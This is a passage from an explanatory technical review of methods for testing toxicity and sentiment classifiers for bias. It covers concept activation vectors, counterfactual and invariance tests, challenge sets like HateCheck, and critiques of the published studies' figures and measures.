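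The comparison texts also affect the CAV, because whatever they have in common is subtracted from it. Nicolson and colleagues saw what looks like this effect in a network that recognises skin cancer. They compared pictures of regular blood vessel structures, and separately pictures of irregular ones, with pictures that had neither. The CAVs for these two opposite concepts were more similar to each other than to those of unrelated concepts. They suspect the shared comparison set caused this, because the pattern disappeared when they used random pictures instead.

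A real network may not simply add its representations of the frame and the word. If the frame changes how the network represents the word, subtracting neutral sentences doesn't completely remove the frame's influence. The neutral words may also be more common or less emotional than the negative ones, and these differences remain in the CAV. The subtraction still removes what the two sets share, and the tester already has the neutral sentences.

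### What each control rules out

Control concepts are sets of examples for which the tester knows the right result in advance. The 2022 study used several, each to guard against a different mistake.

Putting neutral words in the same frame tests whether the frame could have produced the result. Nejadgholi and colleagues found that neutral words scored 0, so the frame and the shared part together can't account for a positive slope. This is enough to attribute the difference between neutral and negative words to the words themselves. They concluded from these scores that the classifier was not sensitive to the sentence structure, which is slightly too strong for a plain average, because neutral sentences in the worked example also score 0 even though the frame raises the logit.

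Putting profanities in the frame checks whether the test can detect anything at all. This classifier reacts strongly to swear words, so if they had scored 0 for every label, the tester would suspect a fault in the code or a poor choice of layer, and a 0 for negative sentiment would be uninformative. But profanity is such a strong signal that detecting it doesn't guarantee that the test can detect a weaker one. The control also works only for labels that depend on swearing. Profanity scored close to 0 for threats and identity attacks, so it can't support a 0 for sentiment on those labels. For threats, a tester could use explicitly threatening sentences as the control.

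Random texts are used to check whether an arbitrary set of examples would get a high score. With a plain average, they mainly measure the shared part. With a boundary, random tweets are separated from other random tweets, so the normal points in a more or less arbitrary direction. If the gradient is similar at most inputs, the slope along each such direction is positive at almost all inputs or almost none. The scores should then be mostly close to 0 or 1, with a large spread, and the random concepts in the 2023 study did have a standard deviation of 0.4. A score of 1 from a single CAV is weak evidence because a random concept can easily produce one. A real concept should get similar scores from one subset to the next.

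The deliberately incoherent mixture of very negative and very positive words scored close to 0 for toxicity, which Nejadgholi and colleagues took as a sign that TCAV responds only to coherent concepts. Taking a plain average would also give this result. If positive sentences are at (1, 1, −0.6), the mixture averages to (1, 1, 0), the same point as the neutral sentences. The score would then be 0 even if the classifier reacted strongly to every negative word in the mixture.

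### Reading a score of 0

A TCAV score of 0 means only that the slope was never positive. This could have several causes:

- The concept lowers the logit. Positive words at (1, 1, −0.6) have a slope of −0.9.
- The label doesn't depend on the concept at all, so the slope is 0.
- The concept raises the logit, but the shared part lowers it by more.
- The examples are so varied that their effects cancel out.
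- The logit reacts only to a large change. The slope describes an infinitesimally small step, so it can miss an effect that begins beyond some threshold.

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, criticise the score for treating negative and zero slopes the same. They also object that it counts a slope just above zero as much as a steep one, so tiny changes in the CAV can flip the result for a concept with little influence. They instead divide each slope by its standard deviation across possible CAVs and use the cumulative normal distribution to convert the result into a number between 0 and 1. A slope of 0 then counts as 0.5, a slope two standard deviations above zero as 0.98, and one two standard deviations below as 0.02. A label that ignores the concept therefore gets a score near 0.5, while one whose logit reliably falls gets a score near 0.

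The average slope with its sign is even simpler to report. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (Walker, 2024) uses it to compare ways of forming concept vectors. It would distinguish a concept that lowers the logit from one that has no effect, but it can't reveal a shared part or examples that cancel out. To detect those, the tester needs to change the comparison texts or split the word list.

### Encoded or used

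TCAV resembles an older technique, the linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained to detect a concept from a network's representations. If a probe can accurately tell negative from neutral sentences, the representations contain information about sentiment, but the network's last layers may not use it to compute the toxicity score.

Suppose the gradient in the worked example were (−0.5, 0.2, 0), so that the toxicity logit did not depend on the concept coordinate. Negative sentences would still be at 0.6 on that coordinate and neutral ones at 0, so a probe could separate them perfectly, but the slope along the concept would be 0.

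A boundary-based CAV is the weight vector of a linear probe, which the tester then combines with the network's gradient to compute slopes. According to Schnoor and colleagues, the probe's accuracy shows whether the network encodes the concept, and the slopes show whether the network uses it for the prediction. Some researchers have extended probes by removing a concept from the representations and checking whether the predictions change. Nejadgholi and colleagues say these extended probes test whether the classifier needs the concept, while TCAV tests whether the concept is an important signal for a label.

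A positive slope doesn't prove that the network uses the concept, because the CAV may also contain a related one. Nicolson and colleagues showed this with artificial pictures of coloured shapes, in which every red shape was a triangle. Their network learned to recognise striped triangles, and "red" got a high TCAV score for that class because its CAV also contained "triangle". The network correctly recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set, so it probably wasn't relying on colour.

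The CAV for negative sentiment has the same problem. Its word list contains insults, so it may point towards insults as much as towards sentiment. Subtracting neutral sentences doesn't separate the two, because neutral words aren't insults either. A better comparison would be negative words that don't insult anyone, such as "grieving".

### One direction per concept, and access to the network

All of this assumes that a concept is a direction in the representation space. Walker divides this into two assumptions, that a flat boundary can separate the representations of different concepts and that a single vector can capture most of a concept's meaning.

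The second is doubtful for a word list that mixes feelings, judgments and mistreatment, since the three kinds may move the representation in quite different directions. If only the direction for judgments such as "vile" raises the toxicity logit, a CAV averaged over equal numbers of the three kinds will have only a third of the slope that judgments alone would give. Nejadgholi and colleagues list reliance on linear directions as a limitation of their 2023 study and suggest that later work allow for curved boundaries. Wenkmann and Garreau also examine a variant that represents a concept as a region instead of a vector.

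The direction is also specific to one layer of the network. Nicolson and colleagues found that a cross shape appeared to make a class more likely when they measured it at one layer and less likely at the next. Complete disagreement across layers was rare, occurring in 5.5% of the combinations they tested on artificial pictures and 2.1% of those on photographs. The toxicity studies used only the representation that feeds into the last layers, so their scores measure what those layers do with the concept.

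To calculate any of these scores, the tester must read the network's representations and compute the gradient of the logit. Anyone can do this for a classifier whose weights are public, like those in the two toxicity studies, and a company can do it for its own system. Perspective API gives outside users scores for a text but no access to the network, so they can't form a CAV or measure a slope.

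## What can be tested from the classifier's outputs alone?

Outside users of a service like Perspective API can test it with unlabelled sentences by making a controlled change to a text and comparing the scores before and after.

### Swapping one word

In a paired comparison, two sentences differ in one slot. If f is the classifier's score, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the two versions of the i-th sentence, the average difference over n pairs is

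D = (1/n) × sum of [f(aᵢ) − f(bᵢ)]

Suppose a system that rates anger gives three sentences about a woman scores of 0.62, 0.55 and 0.71, and the same sentences about a man scores of 0.60, 0.56 and 0.66. The differences are 0.02, −0.01 and 0.05, so their mean, D, is 0.02. A paired t-test checks whether D differs significantly from 0.

The best-known early example is the Equity Evaluation Corpus, a 2018 set of template sentences by Kiritchenko and Mohammad. Seven of its 11 templates have a slot for a person and a slot for one of 20 emotion words, as in "The conversation with [PERSON] was [EMOTION WORD]." The other four, such as "I saw [PERSON] in the market," contain no emotion word. The [PERSON] slot holds one of 40 first names or one of 20 phrases like "my daughter" and "my son".

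Kiritchenko and Mohammad added the corpus to a competition on rating emotion in tweets. They told the 50 teams only that they had to run their systems on a second test set of unknown origin. The 219 submissions each predicted the intensity of one emotion, or how positive the text was, on a scale from 0 to 1. To test for gender differences, Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared the scores for ten pairs of phrases and one pair of scores averaged over names in every filled-in template, which makes 11 × (7 × 20 + 4) = 1,584 comparisons per submission.

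For each emotion, about three quarters of the submissions consistently gave one gender higher scores, as did 31 of the 36 that rated positivity. More systems gave women the higher scores for anger and joy, and men the higher scores for fear. Most systems rated sentences with African American names higher for anger, fear and sadness, and those with European American names higher for joy. Among systems with a significant gender difference, the average gaps were at most 0.03, but the largest gap for a single pair was 0.34.

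A system can pass this test even if swapping the gendered word changes its scores substantially, as long as the changes go in both directions. On the anger task, the swap changed scores more in the systems with no significant gender difference than in the others. When these systems scored the woman's sentence higher, the gap averaged 0.042, compared with 0.019 for the systems that consistently scored women higher. But they scored the man's sentence higher by just as much in other pairs, so the differences cancelled out.

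Averaging the absolute differences avoids this. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, measure the gap for a sentence x as

Gap(x) = average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over all swapped versions x′

A baseline toxicity classifier gave "Some people are gay" a score of 0.98. Replacing "gay" with other words gave scores of 0.46 for "Muslim", 0.28 for "Jewish", 0.04 for "Christian" and 0.02 for "straight". These scores differ from 0.98 by 0.52, 0.70, 0.94 and 0.96, so the gap for the original sentence, which is the average absolute difference, is 0.78. A tester needs both this gap, which measures how unstable the scores are, and the signed average, which measures whether they shift consistently in one direction.

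*No LLM is Free From Bias* (2025) used the 2018 corpus to test four small language models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. All four gave slightly higher emotion scores to women, but their results for race differed. One model consistently scored European American names higher, while another scored African American names slightly higher for every emotion. The survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) describes each sentence's emotion category as its label, but that category records which emotion word is in the slot. The original task was to predict a number, so the category isn't a correct answer for it.

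Language models can also be tested in reverse, by having the model choose the word for the slot. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, had six models choose between two first names to complete a sentence. Over 300,000 responses, the models tended to choose names that were older, more popular, whiter and less stereotypically male, but this tendency depended heavily on the sentence.

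### Expecting no change, or a change in one direction

An invariance test extends the paired comparison to any edit that shouldn't affect the output. The starting text can be a real comment, which doesn't need a label either. Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, took 1,000 comments from each of four online sources, all containing a pronoun such as "he" or "she". They replaced the pronoun with the names of controversial public figures and measured how much the score varied with the name:

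Score range = average over comments of (highest score − lowest score)

Score deviation = average over comments of the standard deviation of the scores

A toxicity classifier scored "I hate Justin Timberlake" at 0.90. Replacing the name changed the score to 0.80 for Katy Perry, 0.74 for Taylor Swift and 0.69 for Rihanna. The range of these four scores is 0.21 and their standard deviation is about 0.08. Adding names can widen the range but not narrow it, so ranges from lists of different lengths aren't comparable.

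Across the four sources, the average range was 0.10 to 0.12 for the toxicity classifier and 0.36 to 0.42 for a sentiment classifier. The sentiment scale, from −1 to 1, is twice as long as the toxicity scale, but the sentiment classifier is still more sensitive after its figures are halved.

Small changes in score matter most near the threshold for flagging a comment. For each name, Prabhakaran and colleagues therefore also compared the comments flagged with the pronoun and those flagged with the name:

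Label distance = 1 − (comments flagged both times) / (comments flagged at least once)

If the classifier flags ten comments each time and eight are the same, the distance is 1 − 8/12 = 0.33. The observed distances were between 0.10 and 0.40, depending on the threshold. These were interpreted to mean that roughly 10–40% of the comments labelled toxic could change label. That is a little high, since in the example the distance is 0.33 but only two of the original ten comments (20%) lose their flag.

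*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presented CheckList, a testing tool that includes invariance tests, in which changing the input should not change the output, and directional tests, in which the output should move in a specified direction. The idea comes from metamorphic testing in software engineering, which compares the outputs for related inputs when nobody knows the correct output.

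CheckList counts an invariance failure only if the predicted label changes and the probability also moves by more than 0.1:

Failure rate = (pairs with a new label and |f(x′) − f(x)| > 0.1) / (all pairs)

Suppose a classifier labels a text toxic when its score is above 0.5, and an edit changes the scores of four texts from 0.55 to 0.48, 0.60 to 0.42, 0.95 to 0.70, and 0.10 to 0.12. Only the second pair fails, so the failure rate is 25%. The first pair's label also changes, but its score moves by only 0.07, which is too little to count as a failure. The third pair's score moves the most, but the pair passes because both versions are labelled toxic.

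For a directional test, the tester might add "You are lame." to a tweet and expect the sentiment score not to rise:

Failure rate = (texts with f(x′) − f(x) > 0.1) / (all texts)

If the scores of four tweets change by −0.30, 0, 0.05 and 0.20, only the last tweet fails, and the failure rate is again 25%. A classifier that ignored the added sentence would pass, because this version tests only whether the score moves in the wrong direction. A stricter test would require the score to fall.

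Ribeiro and colleagues ran such tests on three commercial sentiment services in November 2019, using unlabelled tweets to airlines. The table gives the failure rates.

| Edit to the tweet | Expected result | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a person's name | No change | 2.4% | 15.1% | 9.1% |
| Replace a place name | No change | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Add a random link or username | No change | 9.6% | 13.4% | 24.8% |
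| Add a positive sentence | No fall | 12.6% | 12.4% | 1.4% |
| Add a negative sentence | No rise | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |

Google's service thus rated about a third of the tweets as clearly more positive after a sentence like "You are lame" was added. These results are for 2019 products, but the method is now also used on language models. *LLMORPH* (2026) describes a tool that automates 36 kinds of metamorphic test for these models, including tests of sentiment analysis, without labelled inputs.

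### Adding a sentence to random texts

An append test applies the same idea to concept examples. The tester adds a generated sentence c to a random text x and records the change in the probability p of a label:

Average increase = average of [p(x followed by c) − p(x)] over all pairs of x and c

Suppose three tweets have toxicity probabilities of 0.01, 0.10 and 0.60, and adding "They are terrible." raises these to 0.30, 0.25 and 0.65. The increases are 0.29, 0.15 and 0.05, which average 0.16. Nejadgholi and colleagues used this test in 2022 to check their TCAV scores, and found an average increase of 0.22 for very negative adjectives and almost none for positive ones.

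The append test changes a text in a way that a real user could, unlike a small step along a CAV. But the resulting change in probability depends on the random texts' starting probabilities. A rise of 1 in the logit raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.73, but raises one of 0.01 only to about 0.027. The same effect looks much smaller when most of the tweets are clearly harmless. Converting each probability back to a logit with ln(p/(1 − p)) removes this distortion, provided the service reports enough decimal places.

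The added sentence also makes the text longer. Dixon and colleagues found that toxic comments in their Wikipedia data tended to be shorter, so a classifier trained on such data might lower its score because of the extra length alone. To correct for this, the tester can append neutral sentences in the same frame and subtract the average change in score they cause.

An average can also hide differences between the words in the list. If half the sentences raise the probability by 0.2 and the rest have no effect, the average increase is 0.1, the same as if every sentence raised it by 0.1. In the 2022 study, a mixture of very negative and very positive sentences raised toxicity about as much as moderately negative ones did. Reporting the average increase for each word would distinguish the two cases.

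### When the author of the template supplies the label

Dixon and colleagues, by contrast, gave every template a fixed label. They put 51 identity terms into non-toxic templates such as "[IDENTITY] people are just like everyone else" and toxic ones such as "[IDENTITY] people are gross and universally terrible". A small labelled set like this, built to isolate one behaviour, is called a challenge set.

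One of the error rates they computed is the false positive rate, the share of non-toxic sentences that the classifier flags. They summed up the variation between terms as

False positive equality difference = sum over terms t of |FPR − FPRₜ|

where FPR is the rate for the whole set and FPRₜ the rate for sentences with the term t. Adding 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data reduced this sum from 74.13 to 52.94. Since 51 differences between rates can't add up to more than 51, the published figures presumably combine the ten training runs of each model.

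A paired difference can be measured without labels because it only compares outputs. Suppose a classifier flags 30 of 100 template sentences about Muslims, and 20 when the same sentences are about Christians. The difference is 10 percentage points whatever the correct answers are, but the kind of error behind it depends on those answers. If all the sentences are harmless, the false positive rates are 30% and 20%, and the classifier is too harsh on sentences about Muslims. But if 30 sentences in each set are abusive and the classifier flags only abusive sentences, both false positive rates are 0, and the classifier catches all the abuse of Muslims but misses a third of the abuse of Christians.

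In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) prompted four current language models to detect hate speech in 421 templates from HateCheck, each filled with the same seven protected groups. They report how often changing only the group changed the verdict, which can be counted without labels. Among the 325 hateful templates, this happened in 10.5% for Hy4 Preview, 6.2% for DeepSeek Flash, 2.2% for GLM-5.3-Flash and 0.9% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash.

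To find out which verdicts were wrong, Wang and Song computed an excess error for each group:

Excess error for group g = average over templates of (error for g − average error for the other six groups)

Hy4 missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek 4.4 points more often. Hy4 classified "I really can't stand women like you" as a personal dislike, but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. All seven versions of a template have the same label, so the size of the gap is the difference in how often the model flags the versions about women and the versions about other groups. The label determines whether flagging less often is a mistake.

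The four models were also asked to state their confidence between 0 and 1, which a tester might want to use in place of a classifier's score. MiniMax stated a confidence of at least 0.9 in 84% of its wrong answers, so a tester would learn little from differences in its confidence.

A test suite can combine labelled and unlabelled tests. Marchiori Manerba and Tonelli (2021), in *Fine-Grained Fairness Analysis of Abusive Language Detection Systems with CheckList*, combined labelled templates based on stereotypes with unlabelled invariance tests. They tested one classifier trained on abusive tweets and another trained on misogynistic tweets. The abuse classifier failed 90.8% of the tests that swapped religions, while the misogyny classifier failed 1.6%. The abuse classifier made no errors on labelled neutral statements such as "Jane is feminist", but the misogyny classifier failed on 76.5% of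 them.

A classifier that gives every text the same score passes every invariance test, so a classifier can have a low failure rate on these tests and still give very poor answers. But if whoever writes the test fixes the expected label, that label can be wrong for the classifier being tested. The misogyny classifier failed 97.7% of the tests on stereotypes about disabled, homeless and old people, though a system trained only to find misogyny shouldn't be expected to flag those stereotypes.

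### When the expectation is wrong

Without labels, the quality of a test depends on the expectation behind it, and the tester has to defend that expectation for the particular words in the slot. Prabhakaran and colleagues assume that changing the name in a sentence should not change its score, but they give a counterexample. "He is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" should get very different sentiment scores, because the sentiment depends on the name. They argue that trends over a whole corpus still reveal bias, provided the comments are varied enough.

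Averaging won't help if the exceptions all go in the same direction. "That's so gay" is a common insult and "That's so straight" isn't, so a toxicity classifier should score the first higher. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. Ignoring the asymmetry caused errors when they trained a classifier to give nearly equal scores whatever the identity term. Among toxic comments with identity terms, the new classifier missed 83 that the baseline had caught. One of the researchers judged that 27 of these had an asymmetric counterfactual, while none of the 20 comments that only the new classifier got right had one.

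Garg and colleagues concentrated on non-toxic comments, where they expected fewer pairs in which swapping the group changes the correct label. This requires labels to identify the non-toxic comments, and some exceptions remain. For example, a harmless comment about "black power" may become toxic when "white" replaces "black". Marchiori Manerba and Tonelli instead wrote templates so clearly offensive or neutral that the group shouldn't matter. With the bare frame "[GROUP] are [WORD]", the group may still matter when the word matches a stereotype.

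Large test sets contain too many pairs to check by hand. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) ran 561,297 groups of related inputs on three language models and found that false alarms remain a major problem. A tester can estimate how many failures are real errors by reading a random sample of them.

Sometimes the expected result depends on a definition that the tester has to choose. When Wang and Song added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt, Hy4 missed 13 statements about immigrants that it had previously caught and that HateCheck labels hateful. Its stated reason was that the definition didn't list immigrants as a protected group, which is true. An invariance test that treats immigrants like the other groups would count these as failures, but a tester who applied the written definition literally would not.

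## What have these tests found in toxicity classifiers, and do labelled tests agree?

Most of the results from generated concept examples come from two toxicity studies by Nejadgholi and colleagues. In 2022 they tested how one classifier uses sentiment, and in 2023 they compared three classifiers and checked the findings against labelled sentences.

### Sentiment in one classifier

The developers of the classifier in the 2022 study had already tried to make it fairer by training it to predict which identity groups a comment mentions as well as whether the comment is toxic. This reduced its false alarms on harmless sentences about those groups. Nejadgholi and colleagues chose it partly to find out whether a classifier with good error rates could still use sentiment differently for different groups. They tested overall toxicity and five of the six subtypes, leaving out severe toxicity because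 only eight training comments had a value above 0.5 for it.

The table gives the results for two labels. Each TCAV score is the average for 100 CAVs, each made from 50 sentences, measured at 1,000 random tweets, with the standard deviation in brackets. The changes in probability come from appending the sentences to random tweets.

| Words in "They are [WORD]." | Toxicity: TCAV score | Toxicity: change in probability | Insult: TCAV score | Insult: change in probability |
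|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very negative | 0.87 (0.04) | 0.22 | 0.92 (0.02) | 0.17 |
| Negative | 0.47 (0.26) | 0.12 | 0.77 (0.14) | 0.10 |
| Neutral | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Positive | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Very positive | 0 | −0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Profanities | 0.88 (0.02) | 0.27 | 0.89 (0.02) | 0.16 |
| Very negative and very positive, mixed | 0.01 (0.07) | 0.11 | 0.09 (0.19) | 0.09 |

Negative words, but not neutral or positive ones, push an ordinary text towards "toxic" and "insult", which is roughly what a tester would hope for. For the other four labels, no sentiment band scored above 0.01. Nejadgholi and colleagues find that reasonable too, since obscenity, threats, identity attacks and sexually explicit language depend on other features, such as profanity or the name of a group.

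The 0.47 for moderately negative words depends heavily on which 50 words are used. Two subsets share half their words on average, yet the standard deviation is 0.26, so some subsets must have scored far above 0.47 and others far below. The slope along these CAVs is probably close to zero, so changing a few words could reverse its sign for hundreds of tweets.

The two kinds of measurement agree for single concepts. Wherever the TCAV score was high, appending the sentences raised the toxicity probability by at least 0.09. The measurements disagree for the mixture of very negative and very positive words. The mixture raised the probability by 0.11, almost as much as the moderately negative words did, but its TCAV score was only 0.01. Nejadgholi and colleagues infer that a TCAV score is high only if the concept matters for the label and the classifier has learned it as a single coherent feature.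 Appending text can raise the probability even if the examples have nothing in common.

Averaging explains both figures without the need for coherence. Half the appended sentences raised the probability by 0.22 on average and the other half lowered it by 0.01, so the expected change for the mixture is (0.22 − 0.01)/2, or about 0.11. For the TCAV score, the opposite effects cancel within each CAV, as in the earlier worked example. A score of 0.01 means that, for nearly every tweet, the very positive CAV lowered the logit at least as much as the very negative one raised it.

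The append test mostly missed the downward effect, presumably because the toxicity probability of most random tweets is already near 0 and can't fall much further.

### The same adjectives with different groups

Nejadgholi and colleagues then replaced "They" with the names of seven protected groups and two baselines. The TCAV scores for toxicity, published in the workshop proceedings *BlackboxNLP Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (2022), were as follows.

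| Subject of the sentence | Very negative | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| These things | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| These people | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Women | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Trans people | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0 | 0 |
| Immigrants | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0 | 0 |
| Muslims | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Black people | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
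| Gay people | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Disabled people | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every subject appears with the same adjectives, so the differences between the rows come from the subject. "Gay people are [WORD]" scores 0.93 with very positive words, while the same template with "Women" or "These people" scores 0. This is the study's strongest result because "These people" controls for the template, the adjectives and anything else all the texts share.

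The pattern is more extreme for the identity attack label. With very positive words, examples about gay people, Black people and Muslims all score between 0.97 and 0.99, and examples about women score 0.98 with neutral words. Only examples about gay people score above 0 for sexually explicit content, with scores from 0.73 to 0.88 in every sentiment band. Examples about Muslims score up to 0.33 for threats, while no other group exceeds 0.04. For insults, every group scores 0 with very positive words, so sentiment still has some effect on the classifier's scores.

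Sentiment can still affect the slope when the TCAV score is near 1 in every band. In the earlier worked example for the frame, the shared part contributed −0.5 to the slope, the frame 0.2, and the sentiment words 0.6 if negative or −0.6 if positive. If a group's name adds 2, the slope is 2.3 with negative words and 1.1 with positive words. The slope is about half as large with positive words, but both slopes are positive, so both TCAV scores are 1. The scores support Nejadgholi and colleagues' conclusion that the names outweigh sentiment, but they don't measure how much sentiment still matters. A magnitude score would have helped, but Nejadgholi and colleagues only introduced one the following year.

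Two statements in the paper go further than its results. It describes the classifier as insensitive even to very negative statements about disabled people, but these score 0.41 for toxicity and 0.70 for insult. Both scores are well below those for "These people" (0.93 and 0.97), but they still show some sensitivity. The paper also predicts that "Black people are wonderful" will make a conversation more likely to be labelled as toxic, as an identity attack and as an insult. The insult prediction conflicts with the insult score of 0 for very positive words about Black people. All three predictions are also about the classifier's outputs, but the study reports append tests only for the sentences that begin with "They".

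All seven groups in the study are frequent targets of abuse, and there are no sentences about men, Christians, straight people or teachers. The study therefore can't distinguish a reaction to the names of marginalised groups from a reaction to any named group. The results do differ among the seven names, and Nejadgholi and colleagues suggest correcting this by adding training data, with positive comments about gay people, Black people and Muslims, and very negative ones about disabled people.

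Labelled tests had found a similar problem in other classifiers. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) is a suite of 3,728 short test cases for hate-speech detectors, most of them made from templates filled with the same seven group names. Five of ten trained annotators checked each case, and if fewer than four agreed with its intended label, the team discarded the template that had produced it. The suite includes 189 positive statements such as "[IDENTITY] are great." Perspective API correctly classified 54.0% of these as non-hateful, compared with 84.1% of neutral statements such as "I live with two [IDENTITY]." One of the two BERT classifiers tested got only 21.7% of the positive statements right. These results make the 2022 finding more believable but don't confirm it, because they concern different classifiers.

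*Interpreting Social Respect* (Hutchinson, Pittl and Mitchell, 2019) had already applied TCAV to two versions of Perspective's toxicity model, using collected examples instead of generated ones. The examples included online comments about LGBTIQ+ identities that raters had judged toxic or non-toxic, and positive statements contributed by members of those communities, many of whom were recruited at events such as Sydney Mardi Gras. In version 1, the toxic and non-toxic comments both had high TCAV scores. In version 6, which followed work to reduce the model's bias, their scores were very different, and the positive statements scored much lower than before. Nejadgholi and colleagues, apparently unaware of this paper, described their own study as the first to use TCAV to find bias in a text classifier.

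### Treating a concept as enough

The 2023 study addresses a narrower question, which can also be answered with a labelled test. A concept is globally sufficient for a label if every text with the concept has the label. Negative emotion isn't sufficient for abuse, since "We should admit that in our society, they are oppressed" expresses negative emotion but is harmless. A classifier that labels every text with negative emotion as abusive has learned what Nejadgholi and colleagues call a false global sufficiency.

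They distinguish this from a spurious correlation, in which the feature is irrelevant to the label. Negative emotion is relevant to abuse, but the error is to treat it as decisive. This error is most likely to harm members of marginalised groups, because they use negative words when describing the discrimination they face.

The labelled test requires a challenge set in which every sentence contains the concept but only half the sentences are abusive. Nejadgholi and colleagues took theirs from HateCheck. The 140 hateful cases describe a protected group in very negative terms, as in "[IDENTITY] are disgusting." The 140 non-hateful cases object to such descriptions, as in "You have to stop calling [IDENTITY] disgusting." (HateCheck itself lists 141 of these.)

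In the original HateCheck tests, Perspective flagged 95.7% of the hateful cases and 81.6% of the objections, which is close to what false global sufficiency would look like. SiftNinja, another commercial service, missed all the hateful cases and flagged about a fifth of the objections.

A classifier's accuracy on the challenge set depends on the threshold at which it flags a text. A platform that wants few false alarms sets a high threshold, and one that wants to catch all abuse sets a low one. Nejadgholi and colleagues therefore calculated the accuracy at every threshold between 0 and 1 and took the area under that curve:

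False_Suff = 1 − (area under the curve of accuracy against threshold)

The higher the value, the less the classifier's accuracy holds up across thresholds, and the more false sufficiency it is supposed to have learned.

They applied the measure to three public classifiers based on RoBERTa, which they named after their training data:

- Civil is the classifier from the 2022 study.
- Jigsaw was trained on the Civil Comments data and 160,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages.
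- TweetEval detects offensive language. Its developers first trained it on 58 million tweets and then on about 12,000 labelled ones.

The unlabelled test used the "[GROUP] are [WORD]" sentences with anger and disgust words. The random concepts in the table below are sets of random tweets.

| Classifier | False_Suff | Direction score | Direction, random concepts | Magnitude score | Magnitude, random concepts |
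|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Jigsaw | 0.40 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| TweetEval | 0.50 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.01 |

TweetEval has the highest False_Suff and by far the highest magnitude score. Civil and Jigsaw have similar scores on both measures. The direction score is less useful here because it is 1 for both the worst classifier and the best. Nejadgholi and colleagues conclude that the magnitude score can reveal over-reliance on a concept, and that the unlabelled test is preferable because nobody has to write or label a challenge set.

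### How far the two tests agree

The two rankings do agree on the worst classifier, but this is weak evidence. Two unrelated rankings of three classifiers would have the same one in last place a third of the time. TweetEval also differs from the other two in almost every respect, including the amount of labelled data, the source of the texts and the definition of the label, so any measure that responds to one of these differences could rank it last.

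A second experiment in the same paper allows a closer check. Nejadgholi and colleagues tested four emotions separately, using groups not classed as protected in HateCheck, such as doctors, teachers and football players. For each emotion, they wrote five abusive and five harmless templates and filled each with eight groups in turn, giving 40 sentences of each kind. The unlabelled sentences used the frame "They are [WORD]."

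| Emotion | Civil: False_Suff | Civil: magnitude | Jigsaw: False_Suff | Jigsaw: magnitude | TweetEval: False_Suff | TweetEval: magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Anger | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| Sadness | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Fear | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.13 |

Both tests again rank TweetEval first for all four emotions, but they always rank the other two classifiers in opposite orders, with Civil above Jigsaw on False_Suff and below it on the magnitude score. For anger, Civil and TweetEval have nearly the same False_Suff (0.35 and 0.36), but TweetEval's magnitude score is more than eight times Civil's.

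The tests also give conflicting results for the emotions. In Civil and Jigsaw, disgust has the highest magnitude score but the lowest False_Suff. This may be partly because the challenge sentences for disgust are easier to tell apart than those for anger. Each emotion has only five abusive and five harmless templates, so one badly chosen template produces a fifth of the abusive or harmless sentences, and differences such as 0.35 against 0.28 are weak evidence.

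The challenge sets aren't independent of the unlabelled sentences either. Both come from templates, and the emotion sets take their words from the same lexicon. If the classifiers react unusually to short, artificial sentences, this could affect both tests in the same way. Nejadgholi and colleagues call their challenge sets simple and recommend building better ones from comments that people have written.

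### What False_Suff measures

Some of the disagreement comes from False_Suff itself. A text with a probability of 0.8 is above 80% of the thresholds between 0 and 1. Averaged over all thresholds, the accuracy on the hateful cases therefore equals their average probability, and the accuracy on the non-hateful cases equals 1 minus theirs. With equal numbers of each, the formula reduces to

False_Suff = ½ × [1 − (average probability of hateful cases − average probability of non-hateful cases)]

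This is the classifier's average error in probability. *Threshold Choice Methods* (2011) proves in general that choosing thresholds uniformly at random makes the expected loss equal to the mean absolute error.

Suppose a classifier gives every hateful case 0.99 and every non-hateful case 0.95. Any threshold between the two values separates the cases perfectly, but the classifier's False_Suff is ½ × (1 − 0.04) = 0.48, almost the same as TweetEval's 0.50. This is because False_Suff depends both on whether the classifier can tell the cases apart and on whether its probabilities are well calibrated, meaning close to the right values. A user who can adjust the threshold cares mainly about the first. Nejadgholi and colleagues acknowledge that careful adjustment could make such a classifier work, but point out that it requires labelled data and can be very costly.

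A more serious problem is that the formula uses only the difference between the two averages. A classifier that gives every sentence 0.02, ignoring negative emotion, therefore has the same False_Suff (0.5) as one that gives every sentence 0.98, treating negative emotion as sufficient for abuse.

The published probability distributions for the HateCheck cases show that all three classifiers flag most cases of both kinds over a wide range of thresholds, so they do over-rely on the concept. The average probabilities for the two kinds differ only slightly, by about 0.18 for Civil, 0.20 for Jigsaw and 0 for TweetEval.

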